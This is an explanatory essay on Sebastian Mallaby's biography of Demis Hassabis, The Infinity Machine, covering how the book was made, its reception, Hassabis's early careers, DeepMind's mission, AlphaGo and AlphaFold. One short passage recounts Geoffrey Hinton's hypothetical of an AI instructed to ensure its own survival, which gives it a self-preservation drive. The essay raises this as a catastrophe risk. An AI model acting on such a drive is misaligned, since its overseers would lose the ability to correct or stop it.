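# Sebastian Mallaby's Portrait of Demis Hassabis in The Infinity Machine

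## What is The Infinity Machine, and how was it made?

*The Infinity Machine: Demis Hassabis, DeepMind, and the Quest for Superintelligence* is journalist Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, the British scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory DeepMind. It is also a history of the laboratory. Penguin Press published it in the United States on 31 March 2026, according to Penguin Random House (2026). A Chinese edition had appeared about a month earlier. The American edition debuted on the New York Times bestseller list. Penguin lists the British hardback under its Allen Lane imprint.

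Mallaby came to the subject from finance. He is senior fellow for international economics at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy institute, and previously spent thirteen years at The Economist and eight at The Washington Post. His earlier books include *More Money Than God*, on hedge funds, *The Power Law*, on venture capital, and *The Man Who Knew*, on the central banker Alan Greenspan. He says he has never written a line of code. At the launch event in the *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, he said a book about AI should follow one man, Hassabis, because he settled on AI in his teens, when it could do almost nothing, and his career therefore spans nearly all of its modern development.

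### Terms and dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Hassabis uses the term, is a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Superintelligence, the word in the book's subtitle, is a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Deep learning trains many-layered artificial neural networks on data so that they find patterns nobody programmed in. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding successful results.

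At the launch, Mallaby compared deep learning to reading and remembering every book in the Library of Congress, and reinforcement learning to walking about in the world and finding out how gravity works. DeepMind set itself apart early on by combining the two. Its first notable system learned to play Atari video games, using deep learning to make out what the pixels on the screen showed and reinforcement learning to work out a strategy. In an interview with the physician Eric Topol, transcribed in Metacast's *Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), Mallaby added that specialists in the two methods had hardly spoken to each other. One group was centred in Toronto and the other in Edmonton, and DeepMind hired a researcher who had studied in both cities.

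In the same interview, Mallaby explained his title. Older computer systems worked by deduction from rules, but much human knowledge comes from induction, or drawing conclusions from many examples. Good induction needs an enormous supply of examples, and an "infinity machine" is a system that has mastered induction. He told another interviewer that the title refers to the near-infinite number of positions in the board game Go and of shapes into which a protein can fold. The two explanations are only loosely related, since the first concerns the data a machine learns from and the second concerns the possibilities it has to search.

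In outline, DeepMind's history runs as follows.

- **2010:** Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the company in London. Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, pays $2 million for half of it.
- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind for £400 million, or about $650 million.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul.
- **2020:** AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins with an accuracy that no rival system had reached.
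- **November 2022:** OpenAI, a rival laboratory founded in 2015, releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** Google merges DeepMind with its Californian research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.
- **2024:** Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper share in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

### Access, and who had the last word

While researching *The Power Law*, Mallaby kept seeing Hassabis on stage at European technology conferences. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that he pitched the book to Hassabis in early November 2022 and persuaded him to give a lot of access. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, and a topic that Mallaby had expected to stay on the fringe for a while suddenly got wide attention. Hassabis had agreed to the book when DeepMind looked comfortably ahead of its competitors, but many of their conversations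 took place while it was trying to catch up with one of them.

Mallaby and Hassabis met for two hours at a time, mostly in a pub near Hassabis's home in north London. Mallaby lost count after thirty hours and guesses the total was thirty-five. He also interviewed about a hundred other people inside and outside DeepMind, including Suleyman, who had fallen out with Hassabis and now runs AI at Microsoft; Ilya Sutskever, the scientist who left Google to help start OpenAI; and Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto professor whose work underlies deep learning and who now fears what it may lead to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not talk to Mallaby, though some people who had worked with Altman did. So for the chapters on the contest between DeepMind and OpenAI, Mallaby had dozens of hours with Hassabis but none with Altman, and Sutskever's testimony makes up for only part of that gap.

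Mallaby told Topol that it took long negotiation and patience to get DeepMind's original business plan from Hassabis. The plan forecast superhuman machine intelligence by about 2030. For a biographer, it is better evidence than an interview because it dates from the time, while Hassabis at forty-nine might misremember what he believed at thirty-four.

At least one interview changed Mallaby's mind. For the first year or two, he assumed that clever machines would have no reason to harm people because evolution had not given them a drive to survive. Hinton, in his kitchen in Toronto, answered with a thought experiment. Someone who owns a powerful AI fears that a Russian or Chinese one will attack it. The owner is too slow to see the attack coming, so he tells the AI to watch for it and make sure it survives, which gives the machine the drive it lacked. Mallaby told Ferriss that he thinks Hinton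 is right and that the chance of catastrophe is low but not zero.

Mallaby used AI to research the book but not to write it. Before interviewing a scientist, he had a language model summarise the person's papers and compare them with those of earlier interviewees. He relied on the interview to expose any errors. He once tried having a model write at length and thought the result was terrible.

Hassabis saw the book before publication but, by Mallaby's account, had no right to change the text. When David Rubenstein, the chairman of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked about this at the launch, Mallaby said that Hassabis had seen it on terms that Mallaby first worked out with Greenspan: "this is an independent book. I'm not promising to change a comma." The subject may read and comment, and a long argument follows. A notice of the Chinese edition, Sina's *《哈萨比斯：谷歌AI之脑》* (2026) ("Hassabis: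 The Brain of Google AI"), calls the book the only officially authorised biography of him in the world. But the notice gives no source for the phrase, and it is a repost from another site, under a disclaimer that its contents come from the internet or from AI services.

Hassabis particularly disliked a chapter on his attempts to take DeepMind out of Google, but Mallaby printed it anyway. This is decent evidence that Hassabis had no veto, though the account comes from Mallaby, and the long argument may have led him to soften other parts of the book. It is fair to call the biography "authorised" if that means only that Hassabis cooperated. He also helped promote it, appearing with Mallaby in Intelligence Squared's *Demis Hassabis and Sebastian Mallaby on The Quest for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026).

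### The order of the chapters

Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) has an introduction, twenty chapters and an epilogue. The chapters are not grouped into parts, so the division into periods below is approximate.

| Place in the book | Titles, in order | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The sweetness | |
| Chapters 1–4 | Destiny; "Deep philosophical questions"; The Jedi; The gang of three | Before DeepMind |
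| Chapters 5–8 | Founding DeepMind; Atari; Thiel trouble; Get Google | From the founding to the sale |
| Chapters 9–11 | Intuition; Out of Eden; P0 Plus Plus | Inside Google, before ChatGPT |
| Chapters 12–14 | The agent and the transformer; On language and nature; Project Mario | Inside Google, before ChatGPT |
| Chapters 15–16 | Fermat for biology; The power and the glory | Inside Google, before ChatGPT |
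| Chapters 17–20 | RaceGPT; "We're cooked"; Step by step; Comeback, and beyond | After ChatGPT |
| Epilogue | Turing's champion | |

The first fifth of the chapters covers the time before DeepMind existed. That is a lot for a history of a laboratory, and it commits Mallaby to explaining the company through its founder's character. The introduction takes a wider view, starting with a motive that Hassabis shares with his whole profession. *The Infinity Man*, a review in The Chip Letter, retells the opening scene, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks Hinton why he continues research that he expects governments to abuse. Hinton replies that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", echoing Robert Oppenheimer on the atom bomb.

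"Out of Eden", the tenth of the book's twenty chapters, covers the founding of OpenAI. To understand the title, readers need to know that Hassabis had hoped for the "singleton scenario", in which one careful group makes powerful AI safer by building it first, without rivals. He has rivals from the middle of the book onwards, and by chapter 17 there is a race. Readers could guess the book's argument from the contents page alone. Hassabis gets the money to follow his vocation, loses the conditions under which he thought it safe, and continues anyway.

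The ending supports this. In *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, Barrington points out that the main text ends with David Silver, the scientist behind AlphaGo, who wants to "cross the Rubicon" to a world of benevolent AI guardians. In the epilogue, Hassabis admits that the dream of his life "doesn't feel like how I imagined". Barrington concludes that the cause has outrun the man who started it. This may read too much into the placement of two interviews, but the conclusion fits a question Mallaby asks about Hassabis in a passage that the Council printed in *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*: "He wants to do good, but can he be good?"

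### Is the portrait too kind?

Most reviewers liked the book, and where they differ, it is largely over how much Mallaby likes Hassabis. He likes him a great deal, and did before the first interview. Explaining to Ferriss how he chose the subject, Mallaby described his state of mind at that point as "I love it and I love Demis". The thirty hours in a pub that followed may have affected his judgement, but they did not create the affection.

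A blogger's four-star review of *The Infinity Machine* (2026) calls Mallaby a "huge Demis Hassabis fan" and complains that he oversells AlphaFold, but finds that the book settles down after a few chapters. The reviewer in The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) is much harsher. He or she appreciates the new biographical detail but thinks that Mallaby, by splitting his attention between Hassabis's life and his quest for AGI, never asks whether the quest is honest. The reviewer argues that few serious practitioners expect AGI soon, questions whether Hassabis believes in what he is selling, and says Mallaby keeps such doubts out of a "hero's journey".

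Hassabis is by all accounts a very good salesman, so it is reasonable to ask whether he believes his own forecasts. His 2010 business plan strongly suggests that he did, because its forecast of superhuman machines put off nearly every investor who heard it, and a cynic would have written something easier to sell. Some believers in Mallaby's book are not salesmen at all. Hinton, for example, takes superintelligence seriously and wishes he had less reason to. The Critic's reviewer has a stronger point in citing Suleyman, who told Mallaby he was dismayed by how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of his staff. The reviewer calls this a rare note of scepticism, but it is also a damaging one that Mallaby chose to include.

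At the launch, Mallaby told a story to show that he had not simply believed what he was told and that Hassabis really is nice, but it supports his judgement less than he seems to think. A friend of his, a publisher with no technical training, met Hassabis at a children's party and advised him to build two AI systems and let them compete. Hassabis said it was a very good idea, although AlphaGo had already trained by playing against itself. The story shows a man who will tell people what they would like to hear, which is close to what bothered Suleyman.

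By contrast, the reviewer at The Chip Letter says the book is "no hagiography" and cites its painstaking account of how Google failed to exploit the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, which Google's own researchers published in 2017. The same reviewer still suspects that Mallaby got a little too close to Hassabis, and notes how conveniently the modest Hassabis compares with Altman, the subject of an unflattering New Yorker profile published at about the same time as the book. For balance, this reviewer prefers Cade Metz's older *The Genius Makers*. The Wire's review, *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don’t Know What They Are Doing*, praises Mallaby for returning repeatedly to safety and to the failure of each attempt to govern AI, including those Hassabis was involved in.

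The warmest praise is in the extracts on Penguin's page for *The Infinity Machine*. John Thornhill of the Financial Times calls the book "the most insightful portrait of Hassabis to date", and Gideon Lichfield of The Economist calls it rich and clearly written. Publishers choose such extracts for their praise, so they don't show whether either man had reservations. Mallaby has also worked for both papers.

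Other complaints are mostly about what the book leaves out. Digitopoly's *Book review*, written for the engineering magazine IEEE Micro, praises the intimacy of the account and the way Mallaby explains the methods without mathematics. But the reviewer wishes the book also explained how discoveries get from the laboratory into Google's products, and why AlphaGo's makers fared better than IBM, which lost billions trying to sell its quiz-winning Watson system. The reviewer also wanted the book to cover public funding. Mallaby gives Fei-Fei Li due credit for the image collection that set off the boom in deep learning, but omits the half a million dollars that the US National Science Foundation gave her in 2009, when nobody else would fund her. The reviewer expects the last chapters to date quickly. The Chip Letter's critic found too little about hardware. The main text mentions Nvidia, which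 makes most of the chips that AI runs on, only once.

Peter McCluskey's *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, calls the book "a very good history of DeepMind" and does not dispute its understanding of AI, but it lists some annoyances. Mallaby writes of Oxford's Future of Life Institute when he means the Future of Humanity Institute. He dates abstract thought to some seventy thousand years ago, though there is earlier evidence of it. He compares the language model GPT-2 to a four-year-old and GPT-3, a year later, to a nine-year-old, which McCluskey thinks is far too fast a rise. He also does not challenge Hinton's claim that there are no cases of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. McCluskey's counterexamples are cats that train their owners and a parasite that steers mice. Only the misnamed institute is a clear error; the other points are debatable. Two other reviews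 contain errors of their own. The Critic's places the teenage Hassabis at the games company Lionhead instead of Bullfrog, and Digitopoly's wrongly dates the sale to Google to 2013 and calls the book *The Infinite Machine* throughout.

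## How does Mallaby explain Hassabis by his life before DeepMind?

Before he founded DeepMind in his mid-thirties, Hassabis had been a junior chess star, a games programmer, the head of a failed games studio and a neuroscientist. Mallaby presents these careers as having formed him as the laboratory's founder, and Hassabis says they followed a plan. Independent records confirm most of the events but give much weaker support to the lessons the two men draw from them.

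### Chess

Hassabis grew up in Finchley, north London, in a family with little money. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, retells Mallaby's account of Hassabis's parents. His mother, a Chinese Singaporean, had been orphaned and for a time homeless, and his father, a Greek Cypriot, sold toys from a battered Volkswagen for a living. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations launch that chess was the boy's way out of these modest beginnings.

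Sources disagree about when Hassabis began playing chess. He says he was four in *Far from being just a game, chess has always been a part*, a foreword he wrote in 2018, and Mallaby gives the same age. The publisher's description of *The Infinity Machine* calls him a prodigy by five, and Digitopoly's *Book review* calls him one from six. The later ages probably refer to when other people noticed him. Leonard Barden, an English chess champion, told Hassabis's father that Demis was the best six-year-old he had ever seen.

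It is less clear how hard his parents pushed him. Knowles, going by the book, calls the father domineering. But Whipple (2018) concluded in a Times Magazine profile, *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, that the parents were hardly involved. Hassabis had told him they were "quite bohemian" and had lost track of what he was doing by the time he was fourteen or fifteen. By then Hassabis had moved on to computers, which they did not understand, so the two accounts may describe different years.

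When Hassabis was six, his father told him to do his best. Hassabis wondered how anyone could know they had done their best, and decided that it must mean going on "to the point of complete exhaustion, just prior to near-death". He told this story on stage with Mallaby in London in April 2026, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*. He was recalling his reasoning decades later, and had told the story before, but his working hours are consistent with it. He told both Whipple in 2018 and Ahmed's magazine, Fortune, in 2026 that he starts a second working day at ten in the evening and stops at about four in the morning.

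Junior chess rewarded this attitude. Mallaby described wooden boards fixed under the tables to stop children from kicking opponents who were about to move. He called junior chess "vicious" and said he would not want it for his own child. At twelve, Hassabis ranked second in the world for his age, behind the Hungarian Judit Polgár. At thirteen he reached 2300 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. That is master standard, though his formal title, Candidate Master, is several ranks below grandmaster.

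The turning point in the story is a tournament in Liechtenstein. Hassabis writes that he was eleven and had been playing a Danish master for eight hours. He was trying to hold a draw with only his queen against a rook, a bishop and a knight, and he resigned when checkmate looked certain. His opponent laughed and showed him that he could have drawn by giving up his queen, which would have left him with no legal move, a stalemate. The next day, feeling sick about it, he looked out over a hall full of clever people and wondered what they might achieve if they put the same effort into science or medicine.

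Other versions of the story differ slightly. In *Book review*, from the Substack newsletter Millicosm, Hassabis is twelve and has the thought just after resigning. His motive also varies. In the same year that he wrote the foreword, he told Whipple that he gave up top-flight chess because he was "much better as a generalist" and there were too many other interesting things in the world. Both motives may be true, but only the one in the foreword leads to DeepMind, and he wrote the foreword eight years after founding the company.

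Hassabis's epiphany may have been real, but he left chess gradually. His rating peaked in January 1990, after Liechtenstein. David Silver, the AlphaGo scientist, met him on the Suffolk junior circuit when both were fifteen. Hassabis would come up from London when he needed pocket money, win the local tournament and take home the £50 prize. Asked at the launch whether Hassabis had played for Cambridge, Mallaby said he had "chilled a bit on chess" by then, but Hassabis played in the match against Oxford three years running.

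Hassabis told an audience at Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, that chess taught him to break very ambitious plans into manageable steps. Chess also helped him raise money for DeepMind. He knew that Peter Thiel was a strong player, so when he had a moment with him at a conference, he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of pitching DeepMind. Thiel invited him to make his full pitch the next day.

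### Bullfrog, Cambridge and Lionhead

Hassabis bought his first computer at eight with chess winnings and taught himself to program. He finished school at sixteen, and Cambridge offered him a place but told him to wait until he was older. In the meantime he entered a competition to win a job at Bullfrog, the designer Peter Molyneux's games company. *Life is so rich*, an article from his old school, QE Barnet, says he won, but Whipple says he came second. Bullfrog took him on although he was too young to employ legally, and paid him £200 a week in brown envelopes. He lived in a YMCA hostel.

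There he and Molyneux designed *Theme Park*, in which the player builds and runs an amusement park. Hassabis was also the lead programmer, and he worked on a simple AI that made the game respond to how each person played. It was a huge success. Mallaby says it sold more than five million copies, while Whipple says fifteen million. Hassabis told Whipple that the game's success showed him that AI would be "the greatest adventure you could take".

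Digitopoly's reviewer found the Molyneux of Mallaby's book charismatic and manipulative, and was surprised that working for him left no deep scar on Hassabis. Hassabis came away liking the freedom of running a business. Molyneux wanted him to skip university and offered him a cheque to stay. The publisher's description calls this a seven-figure offer, while Mallaby said at the launch that it was worth more than a million dollars in today's money, which would have been a good deal less in the early 1990s. Hassabis never cashed it. If the story is accurate, it is the best early evidence that he wanted something more than money, because a teenager from a poor family gave up a large sum to study computer science.

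At Cambridge, Hassabis took a double first, drove a Porsche, learned Go and played poker. He disliked the AI his lecturers taught, which was based on logic and rules, because he thought nobody could write down enough rules to make a machine intelligent. In 1997, while Hassabis was still a student, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that Kasparov had impressed him more than Deep Blue, because Kasparov could compete with a supercomputer and also speak five languages and drive a car.

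After graduating, Hassabis joined Molyneux's new company, Lionhead, for about a year. According to GameStar (2002), a German games magazine, he was initially in charge of the AI for the creatures in *Black & White*. Whipple wrongly lists that game as a release by Hassabis's own company.

### Elixir Studios

Hassabis left Lionhead in 1998 to found Elixir Studios in London, with Silver as his partner and chief programmer. Start-up money was scarce. Mallaby tells of a self-described venture capitalist who took Hassabis to a boozy lunch and then offered him a job as a currency trader. But Elixir did find backers. According to Business Insider, it had about sixty staff at its peak, and the publisher Eidos paid £600,000 for 5 per cent of the company, valuing it at £12 million.

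The first game, *Republic: The Revolution*, was supposed to simulate a whole country. The player would start a revolution in an invented Eastern European state with hundreds of towns, thousands of factions and about a million citizens, each with beliefs and a daily routine. When an interviewer from the games website IGN asked Hassabis when he had realised that he could manage a million AI residents, he said he had known right at the start of development.

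Elixir demonstrated the game at E3, the industry's main trade fair. By Mallaby's account, the demonstration crashed, but Hassabis told such a good story that people believed in the game anyway. His colleagues called him "the Jedi", after the mind tricks in *Star Wars*. GameSpot reporters who saw a demonstration at E3, possibly a different one, were impressed by a camera that could zoom from high above the city down to an insect in a window box. Millicosm's reviewer adds that Silver spent sleepless nights getting enough of the game ready to show, and that Elixir still had to cheat by running it on machines with several processors, which ordinary players did not have. No other source confirms this, so it is best treated as a claim about what Mallaby's book contains.

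*Republic* came out in August 2003, after five years of work. The game's country had shrunk to one city, and its thousands of factions to ten. *Republic* scored 62 out of 100 on Metacritic, a site that averages reviews. Exhausted, Silver left and went to Canada in 2004 to do a doctorate in reinforcement learning. Elixir's second game, *Evil Genius*, scored 75, but the company closed in April 2005.

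Mallaby argues that Hassabis "killed the company by demanding too much from the engineering team". According to a chapter summary on the blog tianpan.co (2026), his engineers knew he wouldn't accept a no, so they told him things were possible, and each yes made him more confident. The blogger quotes Hassabis as saying later that "you can actually over-inspire people". This account is plausible, but the summary is not a reliable guide to the book. For instance, the blogger writes that Hassabis turned down a Cambridge scholarship to work in games, when he was really waiting to be old enough to go.

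Elixir's directors gave a different reason for the closure at the time. In a statement reprinted in Rainier's *'Evil Genuis' Developer Shuts Down* (2005), they said that a big American publisher had cancelled a game after a couple of years' work because it looked too risky, and that other publishers had become too cautious to sign original ideas. Chief executive Mark Hewitt told Fahey, in *Elixir Studios to close following cancellation of key project*, that the company would still have money in the bank when it closed. Hassabis blamed the industry, which he said no longer had room for small independent developers with original ideas. In the trade press, VideoGamer's *Where have all the Elixirs gone?* was less kind, remarking that *Republic* and *Evil Genius* had "promised so much, but delivered so little".

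Directors who are closing a company have reasons to blame the market, so their statement does not refute Mallaby. The two explanations are also compatible, since publishers will see a studio with a record of overreaching as risky. But "killed the company" is too simple, because Elixir stayed open for twenty months after *Republic* and released a better game in that time.

Digitopoly's reviewer takes a more specific lesson from the book. Elixir failed because computers could not do what Hassabis imagined, and managing that gap became a theme of his career. *Republic* supports this, because he had to cut it down to run on the machines of the day. So does DeepMind's early work. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the company began with Pong, the simplest Atari game, and that for months its system could not win a point. But if he had learned to match his ambitions to the available computing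 power, he would probably not have founded a company in 2010 to build human-level AI on $2 million. He admitted at Stanford that, as the money ran out, he had wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early.

At the launch, Mallaby himself described a lesson about people. After DeepMind's first protein-folding system beat its rivals, the team's leader wanted to declare victory and said the much higher accuracy Hassabis wanted was impossible. Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings and listened for what he called fluency, a free flow of new ideas that would mean there was more to try. He heard it, so he continued the project under a new leader, and the team succeeded in 2020.

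Mallaby offers this as proof that Hassabis had learned from Elixir. It does show a better way of finding out what a team can do. But the trouble at Elixir was that nobody would tell him no, and when someone at DeepMind did, he put another person in charge. He turned out to be right, but it is hard to know from one success how he would have behaved if the ideas had run out.

Millicosm's reviewer thinks Elixir taught Hassabis less than Mallaby supposes. The reviewer writes that Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, was again caught "overpromising and fiddling with demos", and that Mallaby refuses to make the connection with Elixir. The complaint is reasonable, because a biographer who traces Hassabis's good habits to Elixir should look for bad ones there too. But the reviewer gives no example and doesn't show that Hassabis personally approved any misleading demo.

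### Neuroscience

In 2005 Hassabis began a doctorate at University College London under Eleanor Maguire, a specialist in memory. He told Whipple that he needed ideas from outside computer science. According to the QE Barnet article, he chose to study memory and imagination because AI had so far failed at both.

His best-known study, *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, written with Dharshan Kumaran, Seralynne Vann and Maguire, appeared in the journal PNAS in 2007. Doctors had long known that damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, destroys people's memory of their own past. To find out whether it also affects imagination, the researchers tested five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and ten healthy people for comparison. They asked each person to imagine an ordinary scene, such as lying on a white sandy beach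 in a tropical bay, and describe it in as much detail as they could.

Four of the five patients did much worse than the healthy group. They understood the task and could name things that belonged in the scene, but the scenes they imagined were fragmented and lacked a coherent space. The fifth patient did about as well as the healthy volunteers. Five patients is a small sample, but people with such specific damage are rare. According to Hassabis's Royal Society biography, the journal Science listed the research among the ten breakthroughs of the year.

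Hassabis and Maguire explained the result with a theory they called scene construction. On this view, the brain remembers a day at the beach by rebuilding the scene from stored pieces, rather than playing back a recording, and it uses the same process to build scenes that have never happened. This lets people mentally try out a course of action before taking it, and Hassabis later wrote of a "simulation engine" in the brain that helps with planning.

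This would naturally appeal to someone who wanted to build a thinking machine. Neuroscience gave Hassabis a good argument that intelligent machines should be able to imagine, but it did not tell him how to build one. So tianpan.co gives the doctorate too much credit when it calls the idea a "design principle" for AI and links it to DeepMind's use of reinforcement learning, self-play and planning. Reinforcement learning already had a standard textbook, which Silver read in 2004, and chess programs had been searching through possible future positions for decades.

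He also found that he did not want to stay in academia. According to Digitopoly's summary, laboratory science was too slow for him, and he was more interested in modelling intelligence than in measuring how people display it. In a passage of the book quoted by The Chip Letter, Hassabis says he would not have had the resources for his mission in academia.

### A plan, or a story told afterwards?

Hassabis has said for years that his path to DeepMind was deliberate. He told Whipple that from *Theme Park* onwards it was "a pretty coordinated plan", with a company like DeepMind always in mind. He learned theory at Cambridge and how to run a company at Elixir, and he got ideas from his doctorate. The reviewer for The Critic notes, a little sceptically, that Mallaby "assures us" AGI was Hassabis's lifelong goal.

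Some of the evidence supports Hassabis. He turned down Molyneux's money, put AI into every game he made, and picked his research topics for their bearing on AI. These were costly or unusual choices, and a lifelong interest in AI explains them well.

Hassabis's interest doesn't show that he had a plan, though. When Elixir closed in 2005, he said that making innovative and original games was "the sole purpose of setting up Elixir". Thirteen years later he told Whipple that he had needed to learn about running a company and teams. The earlier statement isn't decisive, because a founder would hardly tell his staff, on the day they lost their jobs, that their company had been a training exercise. But he made it at the time, and it makes the doctorate look like a response to his company's failure rather than a step in a plan. If the American publisher had not cancelled its game, he might have gone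 on making games for years.

At the launch, Mallaby described something looser than a plan. He said that Hassabis "went through phases" and compared him to the people in the book *Range*, who do well in life because they have tried many things. Hassabis said something similar at Stanford, that he had tried to "reuse and repurpose every experience". This is more believable than the idea that he planned fifteen moves ahead, and it allows that Elixir may simply have been a failure that he later put to use.

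Silver had much the same training as Hassabis, but Hassabis started DeepMind. Silver also played junior chess, studied computer science at Cambridge, wore himself out at Elixir and took a doctorate before ending up at DeepMind.

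## What does Hassabis want intelligent machines for?

In 2010 Hassabis told investors that he planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. McDowell quotes him saying at Stanford that people were confused, but "we really meant it". Solving intelligence meant building AGI and, ideally, learning how human minds work in the process. "Everything else" meant the big questions in science, above all the nature of time and of reality. Physics had been his favourite subject at school, but he thought there were too many big questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would help the best scientists answer them faster.

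The original business plan had a different emphasis. As Barrington summarises it, the founders argued that society's hardest problems, such as steadying the financial system after 2008 and feeding a growing population, were becoming too hard for the human brain, and that AGI was the solution. The summary does not mention the nature of time. Some of the difference is probably because the founders were writing for investors, and because Suleyman had set up a helpline for distressed young Muslims before he helped to found DeepMind. Still, DeepMind may have had purposes beyond the ones Hassabis gave when he looked back in 2026.

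Mallaby prefers the scientific version, and he has good reason to call it a quest, because DeepMind had nothing to sell for years. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations, paraphrasing Hassabis, that when Thiel's partners asked where the product was, Hassabis would answer that this was "the biggest invention in the history of humanity" and ask if they really wanted him to name a product. Hassabis also said at Stanford that if the company had failed, he would have carried on in academia or wherever he could. McCluskey takes from the book that Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein at understanding reality.

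In UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine Transcript*, Mallaby finds an early source for this in Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which Hassabis read as a teenager, in about 1991. The book is partly about Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Mallaby takes the proof to mean that logic cannot fully describe thinking, and concludes that Hassabis had met the case against rule-based AI before he got to Cambridge. But the proof is only about formal systems, and it gives no advantage to neural networks, which also run on computers. Talking to Mallaby about his student days, Hassabis said that he speaks ungrammatically all the time and people understand him anyway, which is better evidence of how he thought.

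The book often describes all this in religious language. Knowles complains of "a great many references to God", and reports that one early investor called the search for AGI "finding God's algorithm". Puzzle enthusiasts already used that phrase for the shortest way to solve a Rubik's Cube, so the investor may have meant it less religiously than it sounds. Hassabis says that at his desk at two in the morning he feels "like reality is staring at me, screaming at me". Barrington describes Hassabis's work as a way of "reading the mind of God" in the tradition of Spinoza and Einstein. Spinoza identified God with nature, so in that tradition reading God's mind is more or less what physicists do. But according to Knowles, Mallaby also writes of a machine that would take the place in the cosmos that believers gave to God, a much stranger ambition that Hassabis's remark about reality doesn't support.

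### Why nature might be learnable

Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview for the journal Daedalus, sets out the scientific idea behind the mission. The interviewer, James Manyika, is a senior Google executive, though he asked some awkward questions. "Most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time," Hassabis said, citing the behaviour of a cell, the shape of a mountain and the orbit of a planet. If a thing has lasted, some pattern or process has probably kept it going, and a neural network might be able to learn it. He said an ordinary computer could perhaps eventually simulate most natural systems. He thinks this would support another of his conjectures, that information is more fundamental to physics than matter or energy.

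Proteins show why survival might matter. A random chain of amino acids will usually not fold into any stable shape. Evolution has eliminated most of the useless chains, so the proteins in living things are a small and unusual sample of the possible ones, with some regularities for a learning system to find.

Manyika asked about the limits. Some problems have answers that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, impossibly slow to find. The P versus NP question is whether a fast method always exists, and Hassabis suspects that it does not. This is only a limited problem for his idea, because a problem can be hard in general while the cases that occur in nature are easy. He also points out that a neural network does most of its computing during training and can then give a good approximate answer quickly.

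Quantum systems are a bigger problem for Hassabis's view. Physicists generally believe that ordinary computers cannot simulate them efficiently, and everything in nature is ultimately quantum. Hassabis suspects that a simpler description underlies them, but he gives no evidence for it. If every attempt to learn even an approximation of some common natural process failed, that would be strong evidence against him. Manyika also suggested that the prime numbers might have no structure to learn. Hassabis expects to find quite a lot of structure in numbers, because people developed mathematics to describe a structured world.

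The idea is hard to refute as a general claim, since Hassabis says only that "most" systems are "potentially" learnable. In about 2017 DeepMind built a simulated natural world called Gaia, with trees, grass and irregular bushes, on the theory that intelligence developed through dealing with natural environments. It gave its learning agents tasks such as picking apples. Mallaby told UX Magazine that they made no progress because an agent that never happens to pick an apple never gets a reward to learn from. He blames the computers of the time. He may be right, but someone who believes the idea could explain almost any failure that way.

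Hassabis is more specific about which problems DeepMind should take on with current methods. Each must have a vast number of possible combinations, enough data to learn from (or a simulator that can produce more), and a clear goal to maximise or minimise.

### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Go meets all these conditions. The board has 19 by 19 points, which gives the first player 361 choices and allows about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Deep Blue had won at chess by combining handwritten rules of thumb with a very fast search. This had never worked for Go, where every stone is worth the same and strong players rely on patterns and intuition. AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. It also learned to estimate who was winning. During a match it searched only the promising lines and chose the move most likely to lead to a win.

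AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Hardly any human expert would have considered its thirty-seventh move in the second game, but the move helped it win. Hassabis had been waiting for a machine to come up with something new, and he says DeepMind started the AlphaFold project as soon as the team got back from Seoul. Lee won the fourth game with a move AlphaGo had rated very unlikely, after which the program played badly. A learned sense of which moves are plausible saves an enormous amount of searching, but it can fail when the best move seems implausible.

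There are even more possibilities with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds in milliseconds into a shape that largely determines what it does. An average one could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. DeepMind had data on about 150,000 structures, which biologists had worked out over decades with expensive equipment. The goal came from physics, since a protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that most people expected to wait another ten or twenty years for enough data and the right algorithms.

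He describes AlphaFold as working much like AlphaGo, learning patterns and then searching a tiny fraction of the possibilities. This is fair as a general idea, but it only loosely describes how AlphaFold 2 works. Its network, trained to match known protein structures, predicts a shape directly and then refines it, rather than trying out shapes one after another as AlphaGo tries out moves.

The test was CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of a protein's amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions. The first AlphaFold won in 2018 with a median score below 60 on the hardest targets, proteins with no similar known structure to copy from. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 87.0 on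 such targets. Its typical error was less than the width of an atom, and the organisers declared the problem essentially solved.

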